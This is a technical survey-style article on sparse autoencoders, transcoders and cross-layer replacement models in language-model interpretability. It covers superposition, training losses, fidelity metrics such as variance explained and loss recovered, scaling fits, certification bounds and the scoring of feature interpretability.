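# The trade-off between faithfulness and interpretability in sparse autoencoders, transcoders and replacement models

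## Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and replacement models: what they are and what they are for

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are auxiliary networks trained on the internal activity of a larger neural network, usually a language model, to rewrite that activity in units a person can read. A replacement model is the larger network with transcoders running in place of some of its parts. All three are tools of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by the steps of its internal computation. They are approximations that describe the original network with a few readable units at a time and leave something out. A sparser description, which uses fewer units at a time, is usually less accurate.

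### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which it passes through a stack of layers. Any vector of intermediate values in the model is called an activation vector. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons. One common nonlinear function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

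Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps of a layer as

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}),$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads, the parallel units of the attention sublayer. Each sublayer adds its output to the running vector and overwrites nothing. Researchers call that running vector the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier sublayers have written, so one can split it into contributions and ask where each came from.

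Single neurons are mostly hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the older vision model Inception v1, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Knowing that such a neuron is active therefore tells you little about the input.

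### The superposition hypothesis

The leading explanation is that networks represent more properties of their input than they have neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave this hypothesis its standard form. A network represents properties as directions in activation space, and it uses more directions than the space has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Their overlap causes interference, so when one property is present, others seem slightly present too. The interference does little harm if each property is rare, because properties with overlapping directions then seldom occur together.

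Elhage's group observed this in tiny networks that had to represent five properties of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the properties were common, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

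*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a still smaller example, in which two independent properties, $f_1$ and $f_2$, are each present with probability $p$ and are stored in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. Reading the first as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ goes wrong only when both are present, which happens with probability $p^2$. This recovers a fraction $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each property's variance, or about 0.99 when $p = 0.01$. A linear readout recovers at most half, however rare the properties are.

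Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem. Shi and colleagues point out that if two properties lie along perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both properties even though the directions don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues also found that neurons stayed polysemantic when they prevented superposition by training models with very sparse activity, down to one active neuron at a time. They explain this with the example of a neuron that can only be on or off and four equally likely contexts, each with its own next token. If the neuron fires in one context, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$; if it fires in two, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. This persuaded them to leave the model as it is and decompose it after training.

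### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does the decomposing. It takes an activation vector $x$, rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and tries to get $x$ back. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder computes how active each dictionary entry is,

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big),$$

and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions,

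$$\hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d .$$

Each column of $W_d$ is one direction. A direction together with its activation $f_i(x)$ is a feature. Some authors prefer "latent" for this learned unit, since it is an open question whether it matches anything the network itself uses; where the network's own units are meant, "true feature" avoids the confusion. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

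The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity, with a weight $\lambda$ that the experimenter chooses. Raising $\lambda$ reduces the number of features active on each token but increases the error. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active per token, where lower means sparser.

The L1 penalty in this formula also shrinks activations that should be large. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest encoder outputs, so the experimenter sets the number of active features directly. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets the feature to zero below it.

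No term in the loss rewards readability. Researchers hope that sparse features will also be readable, and in the first experiments they often were. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features, using 8 billion activation vectors (other runs had from 512 to 131,072 features). One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The most similar single neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The loss also does not measure how the model later uses the activations, so the model's output can serve as an independent check on the features. When the researchers set the Arabic feature to zero, the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse.

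The experimenter also chooses the size of the dictionary. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary of this work for general readers, compares it to a knob for resolution: a small dictionary gives a coarse view that is easier to understand, and a large one gives a finer view. Even in 2023, the best possible reconstruction was not the only goal. Bricken and colleagues deliberately used a simple encoder because they worried that more powerful methods for finding sparse sums might recover information the model itself has no way to reach.

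### From representation to computation: transcoders

An SAE describes what a vector contains at one point in the network, but not how the next layer transforms it. When one feature before an MLP seems to cause another after it, the connection runs through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and its strength changes with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one prompt. That finding does not show whether English surnames would have done the same, or whether Polish surnames always do.

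Their remedy was the transcoder, which has the same form as an SAE but predicts the MLP's *output* from the MLP's input $x$.

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1 .$$

With the transcoder in place of the neurons, the direct contribution of feature $i$ in one layer to feature $j$ in a later one is $z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$, where $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ writes and $e_j$ is the direction that feature $j$ reads. Only $z_i(x)$ depends on the prompt, because $d_i \cdot e_j$ is computed from the transcoder's weights alone. Shi and colleagues note that this fixed factor describes the original model only to the extent that the transcoder approximates it well.

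Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, describes the move from SAEs to transcoders as a change from modelling representation to modelling computation, and admits that he had underrated how radical it was. An SAE's features describe a vector, and the description is valid if they are readable and add up to that vector. A transcoder describes how an output is computed, and this description can be false even when every predicted output is right. Olah compares this to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same sorted list by different steps.

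A per-layer transcoder (PLT) writes only to the layer it belongs to. Since similar features recur in layer after layer, a set of PLTs learns the same thing many times over. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read the residual stream at one layer and may write to that layer's MLP output and to all later ones. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations are

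$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big),$$

and the reconstruction of the MLP output $y^{\ell}$ collects what the features of this and every earlier layer write there:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

The loss is again a squared error, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty,

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big).$$

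Here $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors, and $c$ is a constant set by the experimenter. Because $\tanh$ levels off at 1, a strongly active feature is penalized only slightly more than a moderately active one, so the penalty is closer than L1 to a count of active features.

The replacement model runs the original network with $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ in place of each MLP's output and leaves attention to work as before. The CLT was trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model it receives a residual stream already altered by its own earlier errors, so errors can build up from layer to layer. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the errors back in, which makes the outputs match the original model's exactly. From this local replacement model they draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how features, tokens and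 leftover errors affect one another and the output.

### From toy models to open tools

Researchers were training sparse autoencoders on images by 2011. Their present use, finding readable features in language models, began in the autumn of 2023, when *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and, a few weeks later, *Towards Monosemanticity* reported such features in small models. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The survey by Shi and colleagues records a dictionary of 34 million features for that model, about 12 million of which were ever active, and one of 16 million for GPT-4. These figures describe the dictionaries researchers trained, not the number of concepts in the models. Also in 2024, researchers released Gemma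 Scope, an open suite of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and published the first circuits made of transcoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and analysed a circuit in the smallest, GPT2-small, which has about 120 million.

Attribution graphs for an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku followed in March 2025, using CLTs with up to 30 million features. Open software now includes the Circuit-Tracer library, which computes these graphs, and the Neuronpedia website, where anyone can browse features. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Training took 17 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors.

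Enthusiasm for SAEs had meanwhile cooled. Two large evaluations in 2025 found that they were no better than simple baselines at detecting a given concept in a text or steering a model towards one, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give them lower priority. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) reply that these tests all start from a concept the researcher already has in mind. They think the strength of SAEs is finding concepts nobody thought to look for, such as what a model represents while it adds two numbers. The accuracy of the dictionary matters more for this use, because there is no prior concept to check it against.

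### What "faithful" and "interpretable" can mean

The literature uses "faithfulness" loosely. Dunefsky and colleagues use it for two different quantities, the squared error in their training loss and the rise in the model's prediction loss when a transcoder replaces an MLP. At least four things need separate names.

| Term | What one compares | How one measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction fidelity | The dictionary's output and the original activations | Squared error, or fraction of variance explained |
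| Behavioural fidelity | The model's outputs with and without the dictionary in place | Rise in prediction loss, or how often the top token agrees |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The steps by which replacement and original reach their results | Disturb both in the same way and compare the effects |
| Feature recovery | The learned features and the true ones | Match of directions and activations, where the true ones are known |

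A good score on one row guarantees little about the next. Squared error weights a direction by how much activations vary along it, but the model may hardly use a direction with high variance. A replacement can give the right outputs by the wrong steps, as in the sorting example. Feature recovery is the hardest to test because nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers use artificial data that they generate from known features. Such a list may not exist. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they took the recurrence of similar features in separately trained models as a sign that features are more than a convenient description.

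"Interpretable" has two meanings. The first applies to a single feature, which is interpretable if a person or a language model can describe what makes it active. In the common automatic test, "autointerp", a language model reads passages on which the feature is active and writes a description. A model then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* uses the correlation between predicted and actual activity as the score. This tests when a feature is active but not how it affects later computation.

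The second meaning is whether a person can understand a whole attribution graph. Every feature in a graph may be readable while the graph itself is too large to understand. Ameisen and colleagues report that even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The two kinds of interpretability can also conflict, since a finer dictionary may give each feature a clearer meaning but add nodes to the graph.

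With these distinctions, the trade-off in the loss functions looks less simple than a single weight $\lambda$ suggests. Lowering L0 generally makes the reconstruction less faithful, and a model that runs on the poorer reconstruction tends to predict text less well than the original. This is not clearly an example of the claim from the philosophy of science that the model which predicts best need not be the one which explains best. The more readable copy explains the original only if it works the same way, and its worse predictions may be a sign that it doesn't.

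## Reconstruction fidelity and what sparsity costs

An SAE's squared error means little by itself, because activation sizes can differ by orders of magnitude between layers of the same model. Researchers therefore convert it into a fraction of variance explained, or measure how much worse the model predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction. The same SAE can look mediocre on one of these measures and nearly perfect on the other.

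### Variance explained

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares the SAE with the crudest possible guess, which is to predict the average activation $\bar{x}$ every time:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}.$$

A perfect reconstruction has a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 1, and an SAE that does no better than predicting the mean activation has an FVE of 0. Many papers report $1 - \text{FVE}$ as the fraction of variance unexplained or the normalized error.

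Suppose a dictionary has three perpendicular directions of length 1 and the average activation is zero. The vector $x = (3, 1, 0.5)$ has squared length $9 + 1 + 0.25 = 10.25$. Keeping only the largest feature explains $9/10.25$, or 87.8%, of this. Two features explain 97.6%, and all three explain 100%. For the vector $(1, 1, 1)$, the percentages are 33.3%, 66.7% and 100%, so one feature describes only the first vector well. Sparse dictionaries are useful to the extent that real activations, like the first vector, have most of their squared length in a few of the learned directions.

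### Loss recovered

The other common score uses the model's prediction loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The experimenter measures this loss three times: for the original model ($L_{\text{orig}}$), with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation ($L_{\text{SAE}}$), and with the activation set to zero ($L_{\text{zero}}$). Then

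$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}.$$

Suppose the three losses are 2.0, 2.4 and 10. The score is $7.6/8$, or 95%, but the reconstruction has added 0.4 nats to the loss, which is a large increase for a language model. Since $e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$, the model now gives the correct token about a third less probability than before (as a geometric average).

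The score overstates fidelity because it compares the SAE with zeroing the residual stream, which damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction does better. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) put an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 at a single layer and recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure. They estimated that the remaining 1.8% shortfall raised the loss to that of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

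Variance explained can also understate how well an SAE preserves the model's predictions. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists the scores of an SAE with 16,384 features from the first Gemma Scope suite. The SAE explains only 75% of the variance at its layer, but using its reconstruction raises the loss by just 0.11 nats, from 2.94 to 3.05. Zeroing the activation raises the loss to 12.44, so loss recovered is about 99%.

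The score also depends on the baseline. For their worst case, Dunefsky and colleagues replaced an MLP's output with its average instead of with zero. This is a milder intervention, so the same added loss gives a lower score. The added loss itself, $L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{orig}}$, known as delta loss, doesn't depend on the baseline. It is therefore the better number to compare, provided the SAEs are at the same place in the same model.

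### What is guaranteed about the trade-off

To measure how sparsity affects fidelity, researchers train dictionaries of the same width (the number of features) at different levels of sparsity and plot fidelity against L0. They change the sparsity by varying $\lambda$ with an L1 penalty or $k$ with TopK. With JumpReLU, they can penalize the squared distance between the actual L0 and a chosen target. The best fidelity reached at each L0 forms the sparsity-fidelity frontier. One training method improves on another if its frontier has lower error at the same L0.

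Part of the frontier's shape is a matter of logic. Let $D$ be a dictionary with $n$ features and $z$ the list of their activations. The lowest error that any such dictionary can reach with at most $k$ features active is

$$E^*(n,k) = \min_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \min_{\lVert z \rVert_0 \le k} \lVert x - Dz \rVert^2 \Big],$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ counts the nonzero activations. Any description that uses at most $k$ features also uses at most $k+1$, so $E^*(n, k+1) \le E^*(n, k)$. At fixed width, tightening the limit can never lower the best achievable error. Width works similarly: adding a feature that no description uses changes nothing, so $E^*$ cannot rise as $n$ grows.

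This guarantee covers squared error but not prediction loss or readability, and it holds only for the best possible dictionary, which training does not usually find. Gao and colleagues checked how far trained SAEs fall short by keeping the decoder and the choice of active features fixed and recomputing only the activation values. Both squared error and prediction loss improved noticeably for ReLU and TopK SAEs. Some of a trained SAE's error therefore comes from its simple encoder, and a better encoder could reduce it without changing L0. In ReLU SAEs, the recomputed activations were larger on average, as expected because the training penalty shrinks them, but correcting this closed only part of the gap to TopK.

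Reconstruction becomes trivial once $k$ approaches the number of dimensions of the activation. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could also reconstruct everything perfectly with $k = 1$, by having a separate feature for every possible vector. Such a dictionary is a lookup table and explains nothing, so an SAE with a better frontier between sparsity and reconstruction is not always a better SAE.

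### Early sweeps: SAEs against transcoders

In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues ran one of the first comparisons of how SAEs and transcoders trade fidelity for sparsity. They used GPT2-small and two models from the open Pythia family, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they trained several SAEs on the MLP's output and several transcoders, each with a different sparsity penalty, and measured the model's loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text. Transcoders did as well as SAEs or better at every model size, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models.

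This was surprising because a transcoder has the harder task. Unlike an SAE, it is not given the vector it must reproduce. The researchers acknowledged that the comparison favoured transcoders in one respect, since they had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and then used it for both.

A few months later, *Gemma Scope* (2024) reported the opposite for Gemma 2 2B, where transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs on the MLP's output did. Its developers listed several possible reasons. Transcoders may scale less well to larger models or to newer architectures, whose MLPs have an extra gating step. JumpReLU may help SAEs more than transcoders. One of the two teams may have made an error in its code. The 2024 results therefore don't settle whether modelling a computation loses more fidelity than modelling a representation, but they do show that details of training can reverse the ranking.

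### Scaling laws and the constant term

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of size more systematically. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, of GPT-4 and of smaller models built like GPT-4. Error fell as a power law in the compute spent on training the SAE, though the smallest SAEs were off the trend. For the GPT-4 SAEs they also fitted the normalized error as a joint function of width and $k$. Rounded and rearranged, the fit is

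$$L(n,k) \approx 0.61\, k^{0.26}\, n^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)} + 0.27\, k^{-0.085}.$$

Doubling the dictionary's width lowers the first term by about 11% at $k = 32$ and by about 14% at $k = 128$, so width helps more when more features may be active. The second term does not depend on width. The fitted formula gives the following fractions of unexplained variance.

| Width | $k = 32$ | $k = 128$ |
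|---|---|---|
| 131,072 features | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million features | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Constant term alone | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Making the dictionary 128 times wider lowers the unexplained fraction by 0.10 to 0.12. Allowing four times as many active features lowers it by 0.07 or 0.08. Loosening sparsity therefore improves accuracy with little extra training compute, but it gives every description four times as many parts to read.

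Gao and colleagues had not expected the constant term, but including it improved their fits substantially. Taken at face value, it means that about a fifth of the variance in GPT-4's activations at this layer would stay unexplained at $k = 32$, however wide the dictionary became. They suggest that the activations may contain some unstructured noise, which extra width barely helps to reconstruct.

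They call this term irreducible, which is too strong. By their own lookup-table argument, the best achievable error at infinite width is zero, even with one active feature. The constant can only describe their training method at widths like those they tested. It is good evidence that some of the error falls very slowly as width increases, but it doesn't show whether that part is noise or structure that a different kind of dictionary could capture.

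Gao and colleagues also warn that comparing squared error between SAEs of different widths at equal L0 is not entirely fair, because a wider SAE needs more bits to identify each active feature. Identifying one feature takes 17 bits in an SAE with 131,072 features and 24 bits in one with 16.8 million, so the wider SAE gives a longer description when both have 32 active features. Larger language models needed wider SAEs to reach the same error at the same $k$, and their error fell more slowly as width increased.

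The training method also affected the trade-off between error and sparsity. At 32,768 features, TopK gave a lower error than ReLU at the same L0. This advantage grew with width and was larger still in prediction loss. Without preventive measures, up to 90% of the features in a large SAE stopped activating during training, leaving most of the width unused. Changing the initialization and the loss reduced this to 7% in the SAE with 16 million features.

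### The frontier in recent open suites

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the largest open suite of 2025, covers Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes SAEs at four layers of each model, with widths from about 16,000 to a million features and target L0 values of 10, 50 and 150. Every other layer has SAEs at L0 10 and 100. Fidelity improved with both L0 and width, as expected, and automated interpretability scores changed little. In the notes to one part of the release, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the developers recommend a target L0 of 30 to 60 and a width of about 64,000 or 256,000 for most purposes. These settings give fidelity well below the best available in the suite.

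An SAE's location in the model matters as much as its settings. McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs left similar fractions of variance unexplained, but the residual-stream SAEs increased prediction loss more. This is probably because the residual stream carries everything the model has computed about a token so far, so an error there can affect all of it, while an error in one MLP's output affects only that MLP's contribution.

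The team used two methods to improve fidelity without raising L0. For transcoders they added a skip connection, a learned matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ that maps the MLP's input directly to its output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\, x .$$

The skip matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ handles the linear part of the MLP, so the sparse features only need to account for the rest. This lowered the error at a given L0 for both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. It also changes what L0 means, because L0 doesn't count the dense term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$. Some dictionaries also had a short final stage of training that penalized changes in the model's predicted probabilities along with squared error, so that the dictionary would use its features for directions that affect the output.

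SAEs trained on Alibaba's Qwen3 models give another example of behaviour changing while variance explained barely does. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs at L0 80 and L0 160 on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000. Averaged over layers, doubling the number of active features hardly changed the variance explained, but it generally brought the model's predictions closer to the original's. In this range, the extra features seem to carry little variance but still matter to the model's predictions, so variance explained alone would make L0 80 look sufficient.

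He and colleagues also found that a wider dictionary could do worse. On attention outputs, the SAEs with 65,000 features recovered the model's performance less reliably than those with 16,000 at the same L0, and in one early layer they explained unusually little variance. The drop in variance explained must come from training rather than the sparsity limit, because the best possible wide dictionary is always at least as accurate as the best narrow one under the same limit. He and colleagues suspect that the wider SAEs split stable features into less consistent fragments.

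Exact figures from these suites are hard to compare because the model, layer, text and width all differ. As a rough reference point, *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a TopK SAE with 65,536 features and an L0 of 64 explained 85.8% of the variance at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The paper is mainly about the computation needed to trace the frontier between sparsity and fidelity.

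### One SAE for several levels of sparsity

Each point on a frontier normally takes a separate training run. Gao and colleagues found that training a single SAE and then changing the number of active features works badly. When they ran a TopK SAE with more active features than it had in training, the error fell a little at first and then rose substantially, because the SAE had not been trained to use the extra features.

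In the example with three perpendicular directions, the best two features always include the best one, so the problem does not arise. It can arise when directions overlap. Suppose a dictionary has the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(1,1,1)/\sqrt{3}$, and the vector is $(1,1,0)$. The best single feature is the diagonal one, which explains 67%. The best pair is the other two, which together explain 100%, while the diagonal plus either of the others explains only 75%. A dictionary that has to work at several values of $k$ by adding features one at a time may therefore reconstruct less accurately at some of them, and how much less is an empirical question.

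Gao and colleagues' solution was to add up the reconstruction errors at $k$ and at $4k$ during training, with less weight on the second. The resulting SAE worked across the whole range but did slightly worse at $k$ itself. Balagansky and colleagues went further and averaged the error over every number of features up to a maximum $K$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert^2 ,$$

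where $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from the $j$ most active features. They trained one such SAE with $K = 128$ on Gemma 2 2B and compared it with separate SAEs trained at fixed levels of sparsity, with three different activation functions. The single SAE matched or beat them at every L0 up to 128. Training was no slower, since the sums for successive $j$ build on each other, and including only every eighth term worked equally well.

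This is better than the small loss Gao and colleagues reported, and suggests that the separately trained SAEs were not at the best achievable frontier. The experiment used one model and a billion tokens of training text, and the advantage ends at the chosen maximum. Beyond 128 features, an SAE trained with a variable number of active features per token kept improving up to about 512.

### Certifying an SAE

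All the scores so far are averages over a sample of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a statistical guarantee that extends to text outside the sample. They run the model on the SAE's reconstruction at one layer and use the altered model to derive an upper limit on the original model's expected loss. If the limit is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, they count the SAE as having preserved enough of the model's behaviour. The guarantee applies to a particular combination of model, SAE and layer, and it holds on average over text from the same source, not for each individual input.

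The bound has the form

$$R(M) \;\le\; \hat{R}(h) + \hat{\epsilon} + \Delta\,\hat{\eta} + \text{sampling terms},$$

where $R(M)$ is the original model's expected loss and $\hat{R}(h)$ is the measured loss of the altered copy, restricted to features that were active in a separate calibration sample. The quantity $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the average difference in loss that the reconstruction causes, $\hat{\eta}$ is how often new text needs a feature missing from the calibration sample, and $\Delta$ is the range of possible losses. The sampling terms vanish as the test set grows.

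For Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, the results depend heavily on the layer. Losses here are in bits (1 bit is 0.69 nats), and the researchers first blend the model's predictions with a uniform guess to keep the loss bounded. On this scale, the original model has a loss of 5.29 bits and uniform guessing has a loss of 16.97 bits.

| Layer | Loss difference $\hat{\epsilon}$ | Same top token as the original | Bound with unlimited test data | Below 16.97? |
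|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 0.8% | 26.29 | No |
| 16 | 5.45 | 18.1% | 17.05 | No |
| 20 | 3.45 | 36.2% | 12.52 | Yes |
| 30 | 0.92 | 67.0% | 7.17 | Yes |

Passing this test is weak assurance. The SAE at layer 20 passes even though the altered copy agrees with the original on the most likely token just over a third of the time. Even at layer 30, the SAE does 0.92 bits (0.63 nats) of damage, more than in the worked example above. The bound is also predictably loose. The altered copy's loss already includes the damage from the reconstruction, and adding $\hat{\epsilon}$ counts that damage twice, so the bound is roughly $2\hat{\epsilon}$ above the model's true loss.

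A failure is more informative than a pass, because no amount of test data could have made the SAEs at layers 4 to 16 pass. The test may be partly at fault, though. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept a fixed number of the most active features in every SAE, regardless of the rule it followed in training, and this mismatch could make a usable SAE look far worse than it is.

They also traced how reconstruction errors change through later layers. In Llama-3-8B, errors introduced at layers 4 and 8 grew severely within one or two layers, while errors introduced at layer 24 or later started smaller and hardly grew. The squared error at the SAE's own layer therefore misses much of what determines the error's effect on the output, and this matters more when several layers run on reconstructions at once. GPT-2 Small showed much less difference between early and late layers, so the pattern may be specific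 to Llama-3-8B and its SAEs.

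## How interpretable the learned features are, and whether fidelity lowers it

Researchers can measure reconstruction error and prediction loss without examining individual features. To measure interpretability, a person or a language model has to read the passages that activate a feature and try to say what they have in common.

### Scoring a feature

Human rating is the older method, but people cannot rate a whole dictionary of features. In *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), five raters judged features from 81 SAEs for Gemma 2 9B without knowing which kind of SAE each feature came from. For each feature, they saw passages from the whole range of its activation strengths and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was mostly monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one thing. They produced 405 ratings, covering five features from each dictionary of 131,000.

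Autointerp uses language models instead. Its second step, predicting the feature's activity from a description, has several versions. In simulation, the model predicts the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations. In detection, it predicts only whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it is given a passage with some tokens highlighted and predicts whether the highlighting matches the feature's activity.

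*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests SAEs in eight ways, uses a form of detection with 14 passages per feature. Two are the passages with the highest activation, two more come from a draw that favours high activation, and ten are random. Suppose the description is "words about searching", and the feature is active on the first four passages but on none of the random ones. The judge marks five passages as active, three of the first four and two of the random ten. It is right about $3 + 8 = 11$ of 14, an accuracy of 79%. This is only slightly better than the 71% (10 of 14) that a judge would get by always answering "inactive".

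Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, avoid this problem by reporting the F1 score, which ignores correct "inactive" answers:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{hits}}{2 \cdot \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}} = \frac{6}{6 + 2 + 1} \approx 0.67 .$$

The judge that always answers "inactive" gets zero on this scale.

Both scores still depend on how common the feature is in the test. Our judge finds 75% of the active passages and wrongly picks 20% of the others. In ordinary text, the feature might be active on one passage in 1,000. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would then pick 75 active ones and 19,980 inactive ones, so only about one in 270 of the passages it picks would be active. A good score on a small test therefore doesn't mean that the feature is active wherever its description applies.

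The choice of passages also has a large effect on scores. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of passages, the model that writes the description and the wording of the description, and compared the effects with that of changing the SAE's architecture. For simulation scores on the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and architecture accounted for less than 7%. Across all scores and both models they tested, architecture accounted for at most 11%, in a case where the corpus accounted for 50%.

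Average scores were steadier than the scores of individual features. On Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. But for most scoring methods, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as expected by chance. A list of a dictionary's "most interpretable features" is therefore mostly a result of chance. Averages over hundreds of features are more useful, provided the same team scored them in the same way.

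### Can sparsity stand in for interpretability?

SAE training relies on sparsity to make features readable, but the sparser of two equally accurate dictionaries can be harder to understand. One cause is feature absorption, which can happen whenever one concept implies another. Suppose a model represents "mammal" by the direction $m$ and adds $p$ when the mammal is a pig. A dictionary with the directions $m$ and $p$ needs two active features for the word "pig". A dictionary with $m$ and $m + p$ needs only one and reconstructs every activation equally well. Training for sparsity favours the second dictionary, in which the "mammal" feature is active for every mammal except pigs. Karvonen and colleagues describe features with stranger gaps, such as one that is active on 95% of the words beginning with S and inactive on an arbitrary 5%, which more specific features have absorbed.

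L0 also counts only how many features are active, not how much information their activation strengths carry. Quirke and colleagues describe a feature that responds to documentation inside Python code in the top 70% of its activation range, but to all sorts of text at lower strengths. They worried that weak activations like these hide uninterpretable information in SAEs and transcoders, so they trained versions whose features could only be on or off.

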